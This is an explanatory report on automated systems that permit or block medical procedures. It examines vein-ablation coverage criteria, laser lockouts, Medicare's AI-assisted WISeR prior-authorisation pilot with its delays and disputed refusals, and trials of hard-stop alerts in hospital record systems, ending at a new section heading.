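# AI systems that permit or block medical procedures: validation, override, failure and liability

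## What does it mean for an AI system to permit or block a procedure?

An automated gate for medical procedures is a computer system that reads a patient's record, compares it with clinical research or guidelines, and permits or blocks an operation or laser treatment. The term excludes software that only advises a doctor, because a gate's output determines whether the procedure can go ahead. In the strongest version, the system controls the equipment itself, so a surgical laser stays off until the software clears the patient. These systems use artificial intelligence because much of a medical record is free text and the relevant research is in long documents that need interpretation.

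Parts of such a system are already in daily use. Insurers require approval before they pay for certain operations, hospital record software rejects some orders, and pain pumps block doses that come too close together. Nobody appears to have combined these parts into one system, so the evidence comes from studies of individual parts. A finding about insurance approvals may not apply to a mechanism that stops a laser from firing.

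### From the record to the laser

A surgeon might propose endovenous laser ablation for a patient with aching legs and visible varicose veins. The surgeon threads a laser fibre into the faulty vein and heats the vein until it closes. This treatment is a useful example because an insurer's criteria and the specialists' guidelines are both public.

The system has to establish who the patient is. In *Systems and methods for physical and electronic security of medical devices*, a patent for a laser that changes eye colour, Homer (2022) claims a method in which a camera scans the patient's iris after one treatment and again before the next, and the software enables the laser once the two patterns match. A leg has no such pattern, so a clinic treating leg veins would presumably rely on a wristband or a check by staff.

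CGS Administrators is a contractor that processes claims for Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Its *Vein Ablation* sets out what the patient's record should contain. CGS asks for an ultrasound study, a disease class of C2 (varicose veins) or above, and more than 500 milliseconds of reflux, which is blood running backwards past a valve that should have closed. It also asks for notes on earlier conservative treatment, such as stockings or exercise, and on how the pain affects daily life. Software can easily extract the reflux time, but the notes on daily life need interpretation.

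The system must then find research that fits the patient. The obvious source here is Gloviczki, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), *The 2023 Society for Vascular Surgery, American Venous Forum, and American Vein and Lymphatic Society Clinical Practice Guidelines for the Management of Varicose Veins*, which the three societies circulated to members as a draft. Each graded recommendation has one label for its strength (strong or weak) and another for the quality of its evidence.

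Applying the text of a coverage policy to a patient is difficult. CGS counts ablation as medically necessary for patients who meet "one or more" of a list of conditions. One condition is the failure of at least two conservative treatments over at least six weeks. Another is a billing rule about how many sessions of sclerotherapy (injections that close a vein) a clinic should report. A human reviewer knows that a billing rule cannot justify an operation. Software that applied "one or more" literally could permit ablation for almost anyone, while software that required every item would block patients whom CGS would cover.

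Finally, the system issues a verdict, and its designers must decide what it does when the evidence is inadequate. *Auditable medical AI in surgery* (Mastari, 2026) proposes that surgical AI return labelled refusals, for instance when it retrieves too little evidence or its sources conflict. Mastari, who heads a company that develops specifications of this kind, adds that a refusal is "not an instruction to halt care". That works for software that only produces statements, but a system that controls a laser must either enable or disable it, even when the evidence is inadequate.

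### False blocks and false permits

A false block occurs when the gate stops a procedure the patient should have had, and a false permit when it allows one the patient should not have had.

Suppose the gate's rule requires three months of compression stockings before any laser treatment. Gloviczki and colleagues suggest against such a trial for patients with symptoms who are candidates for treatment inside the vein and want to proceed. The recommendation is weak, but the evidence behind it is of moderate quality. *Racial disparities in superficial venous disease management*, a 2025 paper, similarly reports that the specialist guidelines recommend against compression as the primary treatment for patients eligible for ablation. For a patient who fits this description, the three-month delay is a false block. But the Gloviczki draft also suggests stockings for patients who prefer a conservative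 approach or whose other illnesses call for one, so two patients with identical ultrasound results can need opposite decisions.

A false permit could occur with a patient whose ultrasound shows reflux of more than 500 milliseconds only where the great saphenous vein, the long vein of the inner leg, meets the deep veins in the groin. The rest of the vein works normally. A gate that checked only the duration of reflux would enable the laser. Gloviczki and colleagues state that reflux at this junction does not by itself justify ablating an otherwise healthy vein, because surgeons may need the vein later for a heart or leg bypass.

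False permits are probably harder to notice than false blocks. A wrongly blocked patient still has symptoms and a surgeon who wanted to treat them. A patient who has had an unnecessary ablation may recover well and never learn that the vein was worth keeping.

### Where the block sits

A gate can act on the payment, on the order or on the device.

At the payment stage, blocking a procedure means that the insurer will not pay for it, although it can still be performed. *Prior Authorization for Certain Hospital Outpatient Department (OPD) Services*, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, states that vein ablation in hospital outpatient departments has required prior authorisation since July 2020. *Vein Ablation*, from the Medicare contractor Noridian, lists the laser version under its own billing code. CMS decides which procedures need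 approval, and contractors judge individual requests. Since January 2025, contractors have had seven calendar days for a standard decision and two business days for an urgent one. In ambulatory surgery centres, prior authorisation is voluntary, but a centre that skips it faces a medical review before payment (CGS Administrators, 2026). Becker's ASC Review's *5 CMS moves shaping the ASC industry* reports that Medicare launched WISeR, a pilot of AI-supported prior authorisation, in selected states in January 2026.

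A procedure is blocked at the order stage when the hospital's record system does not accept the request. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a review of decision support software, describes alerts that appear when a doctor orders a spinal scan outside the guideline criteria. The strictest alerts prevent the order from going through. The hospital controls these blocks through whoever configures its software, although a legislature can require it to impose them.

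When a system blocks a procedure at the device, the laser will not fire. Controls on surgical lasers now mostly govern who may operate them. The American Academy of Ophthalmology cites federal regulation of eye lasers as prescription devices and the privileges that hospitals grant to individual surgeons. An electronic lockout shifts power to the manufacturer that designs it and to whoever can release it. *Systems and Methods for Physical and Electronic Security of Medical Devices* (2025), an application from the same patent family as Homer's, describes a laser that locks when it leaves a permitted area and stays locked until it receives a command. The claims do not specify who may send that command.

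The three also differ in timing. A payment refusal usually arrives days before the appointment, when the surgeon can still send more documents. An order is blocked while the doctor is entering it. A laser fails to start when the patient is already on the table, perhaps sedated, which leaves the least time to challenge a wrong decision.

### From advice to interlock

Gates also differ in how strongly they restrict clinicians. Clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians warnings or recommendations about a particular patient, is at the mild end. A soft stop interrupts the clinician, who can dismiss the warning without anyone else's approval and continue. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, note that soft stops usually require only an acknowledgement, though the spinal imaging review describes versions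 that prompt for a reason.

A hard stop is a block that the clinician cannot pass at all, or can pass only with someone else's approval. This definition follows *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018). Other authors use the term more loosely. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, an interview study, a hard stop is any alert that a prescriber must answer before moving on. If the prescriber can answer it alone, the alert is only a soft stop under the stricter definition. A study's label therefore doesn't reliably show what clinicians could do, and results for "hard stops" need checking against how the alerts worked.

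Some hospitals remove the option instead of showing an alert. The review *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* found three studies in which a test had been removed from the ordering system or from the clinician's list of preferred orders. The clinician then has no refusal to contest, because the test is not among the choices on the screen.

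An interlock keeps a device from operating unless set conditions hold. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives the example of a pump that lets patients dose themselves with pain medicine. Its interlock typically enforces a gap of 6 to 10 minutes between doses and caps the total over one to four hours. A machine can measure time and quantity directly, but an interlock driven by research would depend on a judgement the device cannot measure, namely whether a particular patient should have a particular treatment.

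How strongly a system blocks a procedure and where it does so are separate choices. A warning on a laser console that the surgeon can dismiss would be a soft stop at the device. A payment refusal firmly blocks the money but does not disable the laser. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that software should gain authority in stages, starting with flagging discrepancies and proposing alternatives only after it has proved reliable.

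### One rule set, one controller

"Centralised" covers two arrangements. Many hospitals may share one rule set, so that the same evidence leads to the same verdict everywhere. They may also share one controller, or supervisor, which grants or withdraws permission for connected devices to operate. Medicare's programme has a national list of procedures but controls no devices. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* gives a rough picture of central supervision, imagining a hospital control centre that monitors hundreds of pain pumps, deals with power failures and reviews audit trails. That centre watches how staff and patients use the pumps, which is a much smaller role than approving each treatment in advance.

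The most obvious benefit of a shared gate is consistency. When North Carolina limited opioid prescriptions by law, administrators put the limits into their own record systems in different ways. Prescribers described a mixture of information screens, yes-or-no declarations and warnings, and some systems filled in a default quantity, typically three, five or seven days' supply. A shared gate might also catch unsuitable procedures that no single clinic has reason to question. Gloviczki and colleagues warn that routine ultrasound in people with spider veins and no symptoms could lead to unnecessary ablations, and CMS presents its own programme as a way to control unnecessary growth in the volume of services. Shared rules are also easier to correct. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert about suicidal patients that relied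 on the general problem list when it should have used the diagnosis at admission. Correcting a shared rule once fixes it for every hospital that uses it, whereas if each hospital keeps its own copy, someone has to find and fix them all.

The same property spreads mistakes, because a bad rule in a shared system reaches every hospital at once and leaves none with a different rule for comparison. Some faults also depend on local routine. In the same study of malfunctioning alerts, a reminder about home medicines misfired when physicians opened the task before pharmacists had finished their part. Someone writing rules from outside the hospital would have little reason to foresee this.

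The research may not support a single answer either, yet an AI system that permits or blocks procedures has to give a yes or no. Of the eleven graded recommendations in the vein guidelines on how to treat the main superficial veins, six are weak, and several depend on the surgeon's expertise or the patient's preference.

It also matters whose rule the system enforces. CMS says that prior authorisation is meant both to ensure that patients get necessary care and to protect Medicare's trust fund. In August 2024 it removed two codes for spinal facet joint procedures from the list of those needing prior authorisation, because revised coverage rules meant that every request would be refused. That decision was about payment, so it left open the possibility of treatment by other means. If the same rule controlled the device, a patient whose case was exceptional could not have the procedure even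 if she paid for it herself.

Hospitals could get much of the benefit by sharing rules while each kept control of its own equipment. A shared controller would also enforce those rules, but one fault in it could stop treatment in many operating rooms. The case for central control of devices therefore depends on what enforcement achieves beyond good shared advice.

### What exists

A short search of the web and preprints, using two queries, found no deployed or proposed system that connects all the steps from identifying the patient, through consulting their record and the research, to enabling the laser. Such a system could still exist, particularly inside a company that has published nothing.

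Homer's patent comes closest. Besides the identity check, it claims retrieving the patient's record data and automatically setting the laser power from those data and a treatment plan. None of its claims covers a comparison with research or a check that the patient is suitable. A patent also shows only that someone has claimed an invention, not that anyone has built it or tested it on patients.

*Apparatus, system, and method for computer modulated surgical laser intensity*, another patent, describes a system that uses machine learning to compare a procedure under way with earlier ones of the same type, and can post data to the patient's health record afterwards. *A Voice-Interactive Multi-Agent System for Smart Operating Rooms* (2026) describes AI agents that operate surgical lights and endoscopy equipment on request. The software checks the role of the person asking. Any role may control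 devices, but only a surgeon may direct the surgical workflow or generate the surgical report. These permissions don't cover whether the patient should have the operation.

Some lasers in clinical use also have AI functions. In Ophthalmology Times' *AI applications in cataract surgery* (2025), a surgeon describes LENSAR's ALLY, a cataract laser that uses AI to analyse images of the eye and to optimise how the laser breaks up the lens. Both functions help to plan and carry out a treatment that the surgeon has already chosen.

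## What has happened where AI already screens procedures?

The most direct evidence on AI screening of medical procedures comes from WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a Medicare pilot that began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies in the pilot use software to help judge whether certain procedures meet Medicare's coverage rules. WISeR governs only payment, so its results concern how well companies apply those rules to real patients' records.

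The pilot was a large change for traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) notes that private insurers routinely use prior authorisation, while traditional Medicare has rarely used it. WISeR applies it to epidural steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators, skin substitutes for chronic wounds and some operations. Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025) lists deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and arthroscopy for knee osteoarthritis among the operations, and CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* adds kyphoplasty, an operation for spinal fractures.

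CBS News counts 13 services in the pilot, while Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) counts 41, probably because it counts variants of the same treatment separately.

CMS chose services that it considers prone to fraud, waste or harmful overuse. Federal inspectors had warned that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700% in two years. CMS left out emergency care, treatments that require a hospital stay, and services where a delay would put patients at substantial risk, according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

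### From request to verdict

CMS picked six companies from 66 applicants and gave each one state. Humata Health reviews requests in Oklahoma, Zyter in Arizona, Virtix Health in Washington, Innovaccer in Ohio and Genzeon in New Jersey, and a sixth company handles Texas. The Center for Health & Democracy Education Fund's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* identifies the data company Palantir as one of four firms in Zyter's consortium.

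Suppose a surgeon in Oklahoma wants to perform a kyphoplasty. The surgeon's staff use Humata's portal to submit recent visit notes, imaging results, treatment history, and the billing and diagnosis codes. Humata's software compares the submission with Medicare's existing coverage rules, and WISeR adds no medical criteria of its own. If the request meets the rules, Humata approves it and issues a tracking number. The surgeon's office puts that number on the claim, and Medicare generally pays.

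Software cannot refuse a request alone, because CMS requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every "non-affirmation", its term for a refusal. There is no matching rule for approvals, which CMS wants the companies to automate wherever possible, so a false permit can go through without anyone at the company reading the file. This is defensible for a payment gate, since the surgeon has already judged that the patient needs the procedure and the main cost of a wrong approval falls on Medicare. If a laser's controller worked the same way, nobody would check its approvals, even though a wrong one could expose a patient to an unsuitable treatment.

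The companies have 72 hours to answer a standard request, or two days if the surgeon can show that waiting could seriously endanger the patient's life or health. The 72-hour limit applies to the companies' own work, so a request that arrives through one of Medicare's regional contractors can take longer.

A surgeon can also operate without requesting approval first. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the review that follows. The regional contractor flags the claim, and the company asks for the patient's records and decides whether the procedure was medically necessary. The contractor then pays or refuses the claim based on that decision. The surgeon has 45 days to send the records, according to the consultancy Forvis Mazars (2025). The patient gets treated without waiting, but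 the surgeon or the patient may have to pay if the contractor refuses the claim.

After a refusal, the surgeon can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a reviewing clinician. A formal appeal is harder to reach, because Medicare's appeals process deals with denied claims, and the surgeon can't submit a claim until after treating the patient. Before treatment, the surgeon must warn the patient in writing that Medicare may not pay. Patients who forgo treatment because they can't take that financial risk therefore never reach the appeals process.

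CMS also plans to waive most reviews for clinicians with a good record. Forvis Mazars puts the threshold at an approval rate of at least 90% over a set period.

### How the companies earn their money

Medicare pays its regional contractors for the cost of reviewing claims, but it pays the WISeR companies a share of what it saves. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* bases the payment for a refused request on the average Medicare spending on that procedure in the region, then applies a discount, the company's payment rate and an adjustment for quality. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for documents about the pilot, puts the company's share at up to 20% of the savings. If a procedure cost Medicare $5,000 on average, a refusal could earn the company as much as $1,000 before the discount and quality adjustment.

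The American Medical Association told CMS that this arrangement could lead companies to refuse necessary care to produce savings. CMS replies that several rules discourage this. A company receives only one payment per patient for a given service, however many times the surgeon resubmits, and loses that payment if the surgeon succeeds on resubmission or appeal. The company also pays for every review. CMS audits decisions against its coverage rules and can withhold payment from a company or remove it from the pilot.

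These rules probably discourage careless refusals of cheap procedures, where two or three extra reviews could use up the payment. They should matter less for an expensive implant. They also depend heavily on surgeons and patients contesting the decision. If nobody resubmits or appeals, a wrong refusal costs the company money only when an audit catches it, and the usual penalty looks small. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) presents about 1,000 pages that EFF obtained through its lawsuit, including a CMS guide under which low quality scores reduce a company's payments by only 5 to 10%. The company in the example above would still receive at least $900.

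A company that screens procedures gains when it wrongly refuses a request, and patients and surgeons have to do much of the work of exposing those errors. This does not prove that any company refused a request in order to make money.

### What happened to the number of procedures

In October 2026, Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first study of the pilot's effects as a research letter in *JAMA*. They used Epic Cosmos, a database of more than 310 million patient records from hospitals and clinics across the United States.

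They used difference-in-differences, measuring how use of the covered services changed in the six pilot states between 2024–2025 and the first six months of 2026, then subtracting the change in the rest of the country over the same period. If back injections were becoming less popular everywhere, the subtraction would remove that trend and leave the change specific to the pilot states.

Epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% (109.6 visits a month) and the other covered services by 19.5% (56.3 visits a month), according to HealthDay (2026). These figures imply that an average pilot state started with roughly 730 injection visits and 290 other visits a month.

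The result depends on the assumption that the pilot states would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest of the country. CMS chose the states using factors such as how many of these procedures they performed, rather than at random, so their trends could have differed anyway. Neprash and Barnett tested for this with services that CMS had planned to include in WISeR but left out. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports no significant change in those services, so a general decline in the pilot states is an unlikely explanation.

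Accounts differ on which patients the study counted. In a physician's commentary, *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, Levin-Scherz (2026) says the figures cover all patients in the database. The University of Minnesota and HealthDay both say they cover traditional Medicare patients. The university's account deserves more weight because Neprash works there.

The effect also weakened quickly for injections, from about 21% in the first quarter of 2026 to about 9% in the second, while for the other services it weakened from 21% to 18%. The companies may have fixed early problems with their systems, or clinicians may have learned what to put in a request. Some patients who waited through the winter may also have had their injections in the spring, which would make the second quarter's fall look smaller. Barnett takes the trend as a sign that doctors are adapting,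 and he questions whether the extra work is worthwhile if it barely changes who gets care.

The study counts visits, so it cannot show whether patients needed the procedures they didn't have. A visit may be missing because a company correctly refused an unsuitable operation or wrongly refused a suitable one, because a surgeon decided that an injection wasn't worth the paperwork, or because the patient was still waiting in June.

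Some patients may have gone elsewhere. Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma who has regular epidurals for back pain, told reporters that he might travel to Kansas to avoid the approval process. Such a trip would lower the visit count in a pilot state and raise it in a comparison state without changing his treatment. A New Jersey physician described a patient who went to hospital for more expensive care before the authorisation arrived.

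CMS had reason to expect that some of these procedures were unnecessary, so part of the fall may well have spared patients useless treatment. To estimate that part, clinicians would have to review the records of people who went without a procedure and track their outcomes.

The study also does not isolate the effect of AI. It compares states that required approval, with software involved in the reviews, with states that mostly required none. Human reviewers applying the same rules might have produced a similar fall. In the notice that announced WISeR, CMS (2025) cites significant reductions in spending under its earlier prior authorisation programmes, in which regional contractors reviewed the requests. The approval requirement itself may account for much of the decline, whether people or software review the requests.

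### Approval rates

Humata's chief executive, Jeremy Friese, told reporters that there is an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval. This is a much narrower claim than an 88% approval rate. If doctors submitted 100 requests and the records supported approval in 50, 44 would be approved immediately. The figure also implies that 12% of the requests Humata regards as justified don't get an immediate yes, although a clinician may approve them later.

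In Washington, by contrast, one contractor approved 47% of the requests it decided up to 30 March, according to the Center for Health & Democracy Education Fund, which campaigns to end WISeR. This is consistent with the records that EFF obtained, in which Virtix, the state's reviewer, refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. Virtix and one other company together refused more than 20,000 requests, but that figure comes without the total number of requests, so it doesn't give a refusal rate.

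Humata's 88% covers only the justified requests, while Virtix's 47% covers all decisions, so the figures don't show that Humata was more willing to approve requests. It is also unclear how resubmissions were counted. A request refused for a missing scan and approved once the surgeon sends it could count as one refusal and one approval.

Even a properly calculated approval rate would not measure accuracy. A rate of 47% could mean that Virtix wrongly refused thousands of patients, that surgeons left out documents, or that many of the procedures did not meet Medicare's criteria. To tell these apart, someone would have to check a sample of decisions against the records. CMS performs such audits. EFF asked for any tests of the companies' technology for accuracy, bias or hallucinations (false statements that an AI system generates). Its list of the records released so far includes a guide to the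 audits and quality measures but no results.

Approval rates can be a poor measure of screening, as the launch in Ohio shows. About a month beforehand, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software lacked some functions and that it hadn't fully tested the system. CMS kept the start date. Innovaccer then said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, which would have produced a 100% approval rate without any screening.

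### Delays and missing letters

The companies missed the 72-hour target for many requests during the first months. In one contractor's status report, EFF found a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days.

CMS wrote to four of the six companies about their performance between January and March. Hanson's Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes the letters, which became public in late October. On 6 February CMS told Genzeon that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Three weeks later it wrote to Zyter after learning that the company had sent no decision letters to clinicians or patients. In March it questioned Virtix about blank or incomplete letters and about patterns in its refusals. CMS had given Innovaccer an extra month to open its portal. When the company missed the new date, CMS demanded a plan to correct the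 problem and threatened to withhold payment.

Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had resolved most causes of the backlog. Zyter explained that it had joined the pilot about a month after the others. It described its problems as technical, denied that they had affected clinical review, and said that by the end of February it was meeting the deadlines. The released documents contain no written reply from Virtix or Innovaccer.

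Many of these failures had little to do with medical judgement. Faulty administration can delay treatment even when a screening system refuses hardly anyone. Genzeon could have made the correct decision about all 459 of its patients and still left them waiting, because the surgeon had no letter to act on. In Ohio, clinicians were still complaining of long waits in March, after Innovaccer had promised automatic approvals. One described patients calling the office in tears because their pain procedures were on hold. Another had waited more than six weeks for a tracking number.

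The Office of Senator Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* presents the best figures on waiting times, which come from a hospital association's April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state. Patients there had previously had their procedures in about two weeks, but under WISeR the approval alone was taking four to eight weeks. Earlier in the year, the University of Washington's medical system had nearly 100 patients waiting for epidural injections.

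These figures come from groups with an interest in the outcome. The hospitals have to do the extra paperwork, Cantwell opposes the pilot, and clinicians with a grievance were probably more likely to fill in a feedback form. CMS's letters are stronger evidence that the delays occurred, since the agency was criticising its own programme. But as Hanson points out, the letters do not establish that any patient lost necessary care. They also cover only the first three months, so they can't show whether the companies have since caught up.

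Payment was slow too. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, reported waits of six to eight weeks for claims that Medicare is supposed to pay within 15 days. A Zyter executive acknowledged in April that the company had a large payment backlog going back to January. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre running the pilot, said work to clear it was under way.

### Did the software misread the records?

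Several clinicians believe that it did. Webb said he had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness. The company still refused the operation, citing numbness, which the reviewer believed ruled it out. A doctor in Arizona requested a neck injection for a patient and was refused on the grounds that the patient was not eligible for mid-back procedures. A supervisor at another Oklahoma practice said reviewers had requested scans that were already in the file.

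Friese said he had not heard of any AI hallucinations. CBS News also asked Sutton about the suspected errors, who replied that CMS appreciates feedback and will use it to help clinicians understand the process. Neither answer explains what went wrong in these cases.

No one outside the companies can tell whether software or a person made the mistake in Webb's case. A program or a hurried reviewer could have picked out the word "numbness" and missed the "no" in front of it. In either case, if the company followed CMS's rule, a clinician looked at the request before the refusal went out and did not correct the error. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports EFF's argument that human review protects patients only when reviewers have enough time and the authority to overrule the software. Critics of the pilot also worry about automation bias, the tendency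 to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

A handful of disputed cases can't show how often the companies misread records, but they suggest an easy improvement. If every refusal had quoted the passage in the record it was based on, Webb could have pointed out the mistake in a minute, and the reviewing clinician might have noticed it first.

### Who now makes the decision

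HHS, the government department that includes CMS, says WISeR doesn't change anyone's rights because the coverage rules have not changed. GAO disagreed in May 2026. It concluded that the pilot had in effect transferred the decision on each claim to the companies, because the regional contractors still formally pay or deny claims but must follow the company's decision. GAO added that new technology and a different payment arrangement could change which claims succeed, even under the same rules.

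GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. To reach that legal conclusion, GAO only had to show that the pilot could change outcomes, and it said the pilot's actual effect on coverage decisions was still unclear.

HHS also described the pilot as voluntary. GAO accepted that this was true for the companies but found that it was largely untrue for doctors, who can only choose between requesting approval beforehand and having the company review the claim afterwards. Before WISeR, Medicare's contractors manually reviewed less than 1% of claims.

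Congress has not stopped the pilot. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had approved a ban on funding WISeR a month earlier, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the programme running expires on 11 December 2026, which gives opponents another chance to stop it.

CMS has considered expanding the program. An internal plan from June 2025, among the records that EFF released, lists possible additions, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulance transport, some of which would need an urgent decision. CMS currently excludes treatments that patients cannot safely wait for, so the delays in early 2026 affected people whose procedures it had classed as safe to postpone.

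## Do blocks in clinical software help patients?

Blocks in hospital record systems can sharply change what clinicians order. It is much less certain that they make patients healthier, because few studies measure both the harm a block prevents and the harm it causes. Unlike WISeR, one of these blocks has gone through a randomised trial.

### A block that worked and was withdrawn

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists phoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some kept doing it. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the university, and his colleagues tested whether software could do better. In August 2006 they randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals (1,971 by a later count) to a new on-screen block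 or to the usual phone call.

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how the block worked. When a clinician ordered warfarin or the antibiotic for a patient already taking the other, the software opened a window stating that the order could not go through. A clinician who wanted warfarin had to stop the antibiotic first, and one who urgently needed the antibiotic had to phone the pharmacy. The only way past the block without a pharmacist was to state that the antibiotic was for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. Clinicians gave that reason for only seven alerts. Strom's team called the design a "nearly hard stop" because it left these routes open.

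The researchers counted a success whenever the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians with the block succeeded after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), and the other group succeeded on 20 of the 148 occasions when the alert would have appeared (13.5%). Clinicians therefore reordered 43% of the time with the block and 86% without it. Strom and Schinnar write that the block made clinicians 88% less likely to reorder, which is the reduction in the odds of reordering, not in the percentage. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, though the groups still differed at the end.

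The university's ethics board at first questioned the trial because the block seemed so certain to work that withholding it from half the clinicians looked unethical. The board eventually agreed to the trial with a plan for monthly monitoring, which found four patients whose treatment the block had disrupted. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two had their warfarin delayed, one by a day and one by three days. Because of these disruptions, the board stopped the trial after about six months.

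The block could appear successful and still be unsafe because every abandoned order counted as a good result. The measure did not distinguish between a doctor who gave up a dangerous combination and one who meant to phone the pharmacy, got distracted and left a sick patient without the antibiotic. HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm than Good?* reports that Strom thought this kind of distraction probably caused the delays. The alerts in the blocked group involved only 52 patients, so four disrupted treatments amount to about one patient in 13.

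Accounts differ on whether anyone was harmed. Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the block "actually hurt people", while Penn Medicine, the university's own health system, reported that none of the four came to harm. Strom and Schinnar report that the researchers searched the four patients' records and found no infection or clotting problem that the delays could have caused, but that the patients had still gone without drugs they needed. David Bates, a Boston physician who wrote an editorial on the trial, considered the antibiotic delays the more worrying. He thought going without the best drug for a serious infection was riskier for those patients than the drug combination the block was meant to prevent.

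Nobody knows whether the block did more good than harm, because the researchers did not count the bleeds it prevented. The trial also provides little evidence on how hard stops compare with soft ones. HCPLive describes the comparison group as seeing a warning they could easily dismiss, but Strom and Schinnar, who ran the trial, say that those clinicians got a phone call from a pharmacist. After the trial, the hospitals went back to the phone calls. About 300 of their patients a year were still receiving both drugs, some for good reason.

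### How large is the usual effect?

Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of hard stops. Processes of care, such as ordering the right test, improved in 88% of the studies that measured them, and health outcomes improved in 79%. The 79% figure probably overstates the benefit to patients' health. TechTarget's summary, *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, swaps the two percentages but includes a breakdown from the body of the review. Of 15 studies of how hospitals delivered care, 11 found an improvement, but only half of the studies of patients' own health did. The improvements included fewer blood clots in trauma patients and fewer allergic reactions to drugs.

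Counting studies this way doesn't show how large the effects were, since a tiny improvement counts as much as a dramatic one. Hospitals may also be less likely to write up a block that failed than one that worked.

*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) gives a better estimate of the size of the effect, though for clinical decision support in general. It pooled 122 controlled trials with 1.2 million patients. On average, the software raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points, which would bring a typical comparison group from 39% to about 45%. In the 30 trials that also recorded clinical results, such as whether patients reached a target blood pressure, the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points.

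Strom's block raised the desired response by 44 points, far above that average, although his team counted alerts and Kwan's counted patients. A quarter of the trials that Kwan and colleagues pooled also reported large gains, of 10 points or more, and one reached 62. Gains were larger in trials in children and in trials where few patients had been getting the recommended care, but these two features left most of the variation unexplained.

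A small average gain could still be worthwhile if the software did no harm. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), found moderately strong evidence that such software reduces medication errors and weaker evidence that it prevents injuries from drugs. The review could not estimate the net benefit because researchers generally report benefits and harms in different studies. Strom's trial is valuable partly because his team looked for both the intended and unintended effects of the block on treatment.

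### Hard stops against soft stops

Only four of the studies that Powers and colleagues reviewed compared hard stops directly with soft stops. Hard stops did better in three. In the fourth, on reminders to renew orders for restraining a patient, both kinds of alert did better than no alert, but neither did better than the other. One of the four measured an effect on the delivery of care and found that a hard stop on duplicate laboratory tests saved significantly more money. None compared how often patients came to harm, so the evidence favours hard stops for changing behaviour but does not show whether they are safer.

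Kwan and colleagues found a similar pattern among milder systems. Software that required clinicians to give a reason for declining its advice had effects 4.8 points larger than software that did not, though the difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 10 points.

A newer study, *Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026), compares a warning with a block on tests for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea, at a 652-bed hospital in New York state. Laxatives also cause diarrhoea, and 35 of 89 patients who tested positive had taken them in the previous 48 hours. The hospital first introduced a warning, and for six months a physician contacted everyone who ignored it and asked them to cancel the test. The hospital's infection rate did not change. The hospital then blocked the test for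 patients on laxatives, and the rate fell.

The hard stop followed months of phone calls and teaching, so it may have benefited from them. The outcome measure is a bigger problem. American hospitals report every new positive test and can lose money if they have too many, so blocking tests lowers the reported rate whether or not fewer patients are ill. Many of the blocked tests would probably have been misleading, but some could have detected a real infection in a patient who happened to be taking a laxative. The researchers report nothing about missed or late diagnoses.

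The same doubt applies to a more striking result from Henry Ford Health in Detroit. *Changing the culture of urine culturing* (2026) evaluates a hard stop on urine cultures for patients with catheters, and AONL's *EMR 'hard stop' reduces CAUTI rates* reports that catheter-associated infections fell by 86% across five hospitals. Hospitals find these infections by culturing urine, so some of the fall may reflect infections that nobody tested for. The study also compared periods before and after the change, and the earlier period included the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, when hospitals were operating far from normally.

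### Procedures, scans and operations

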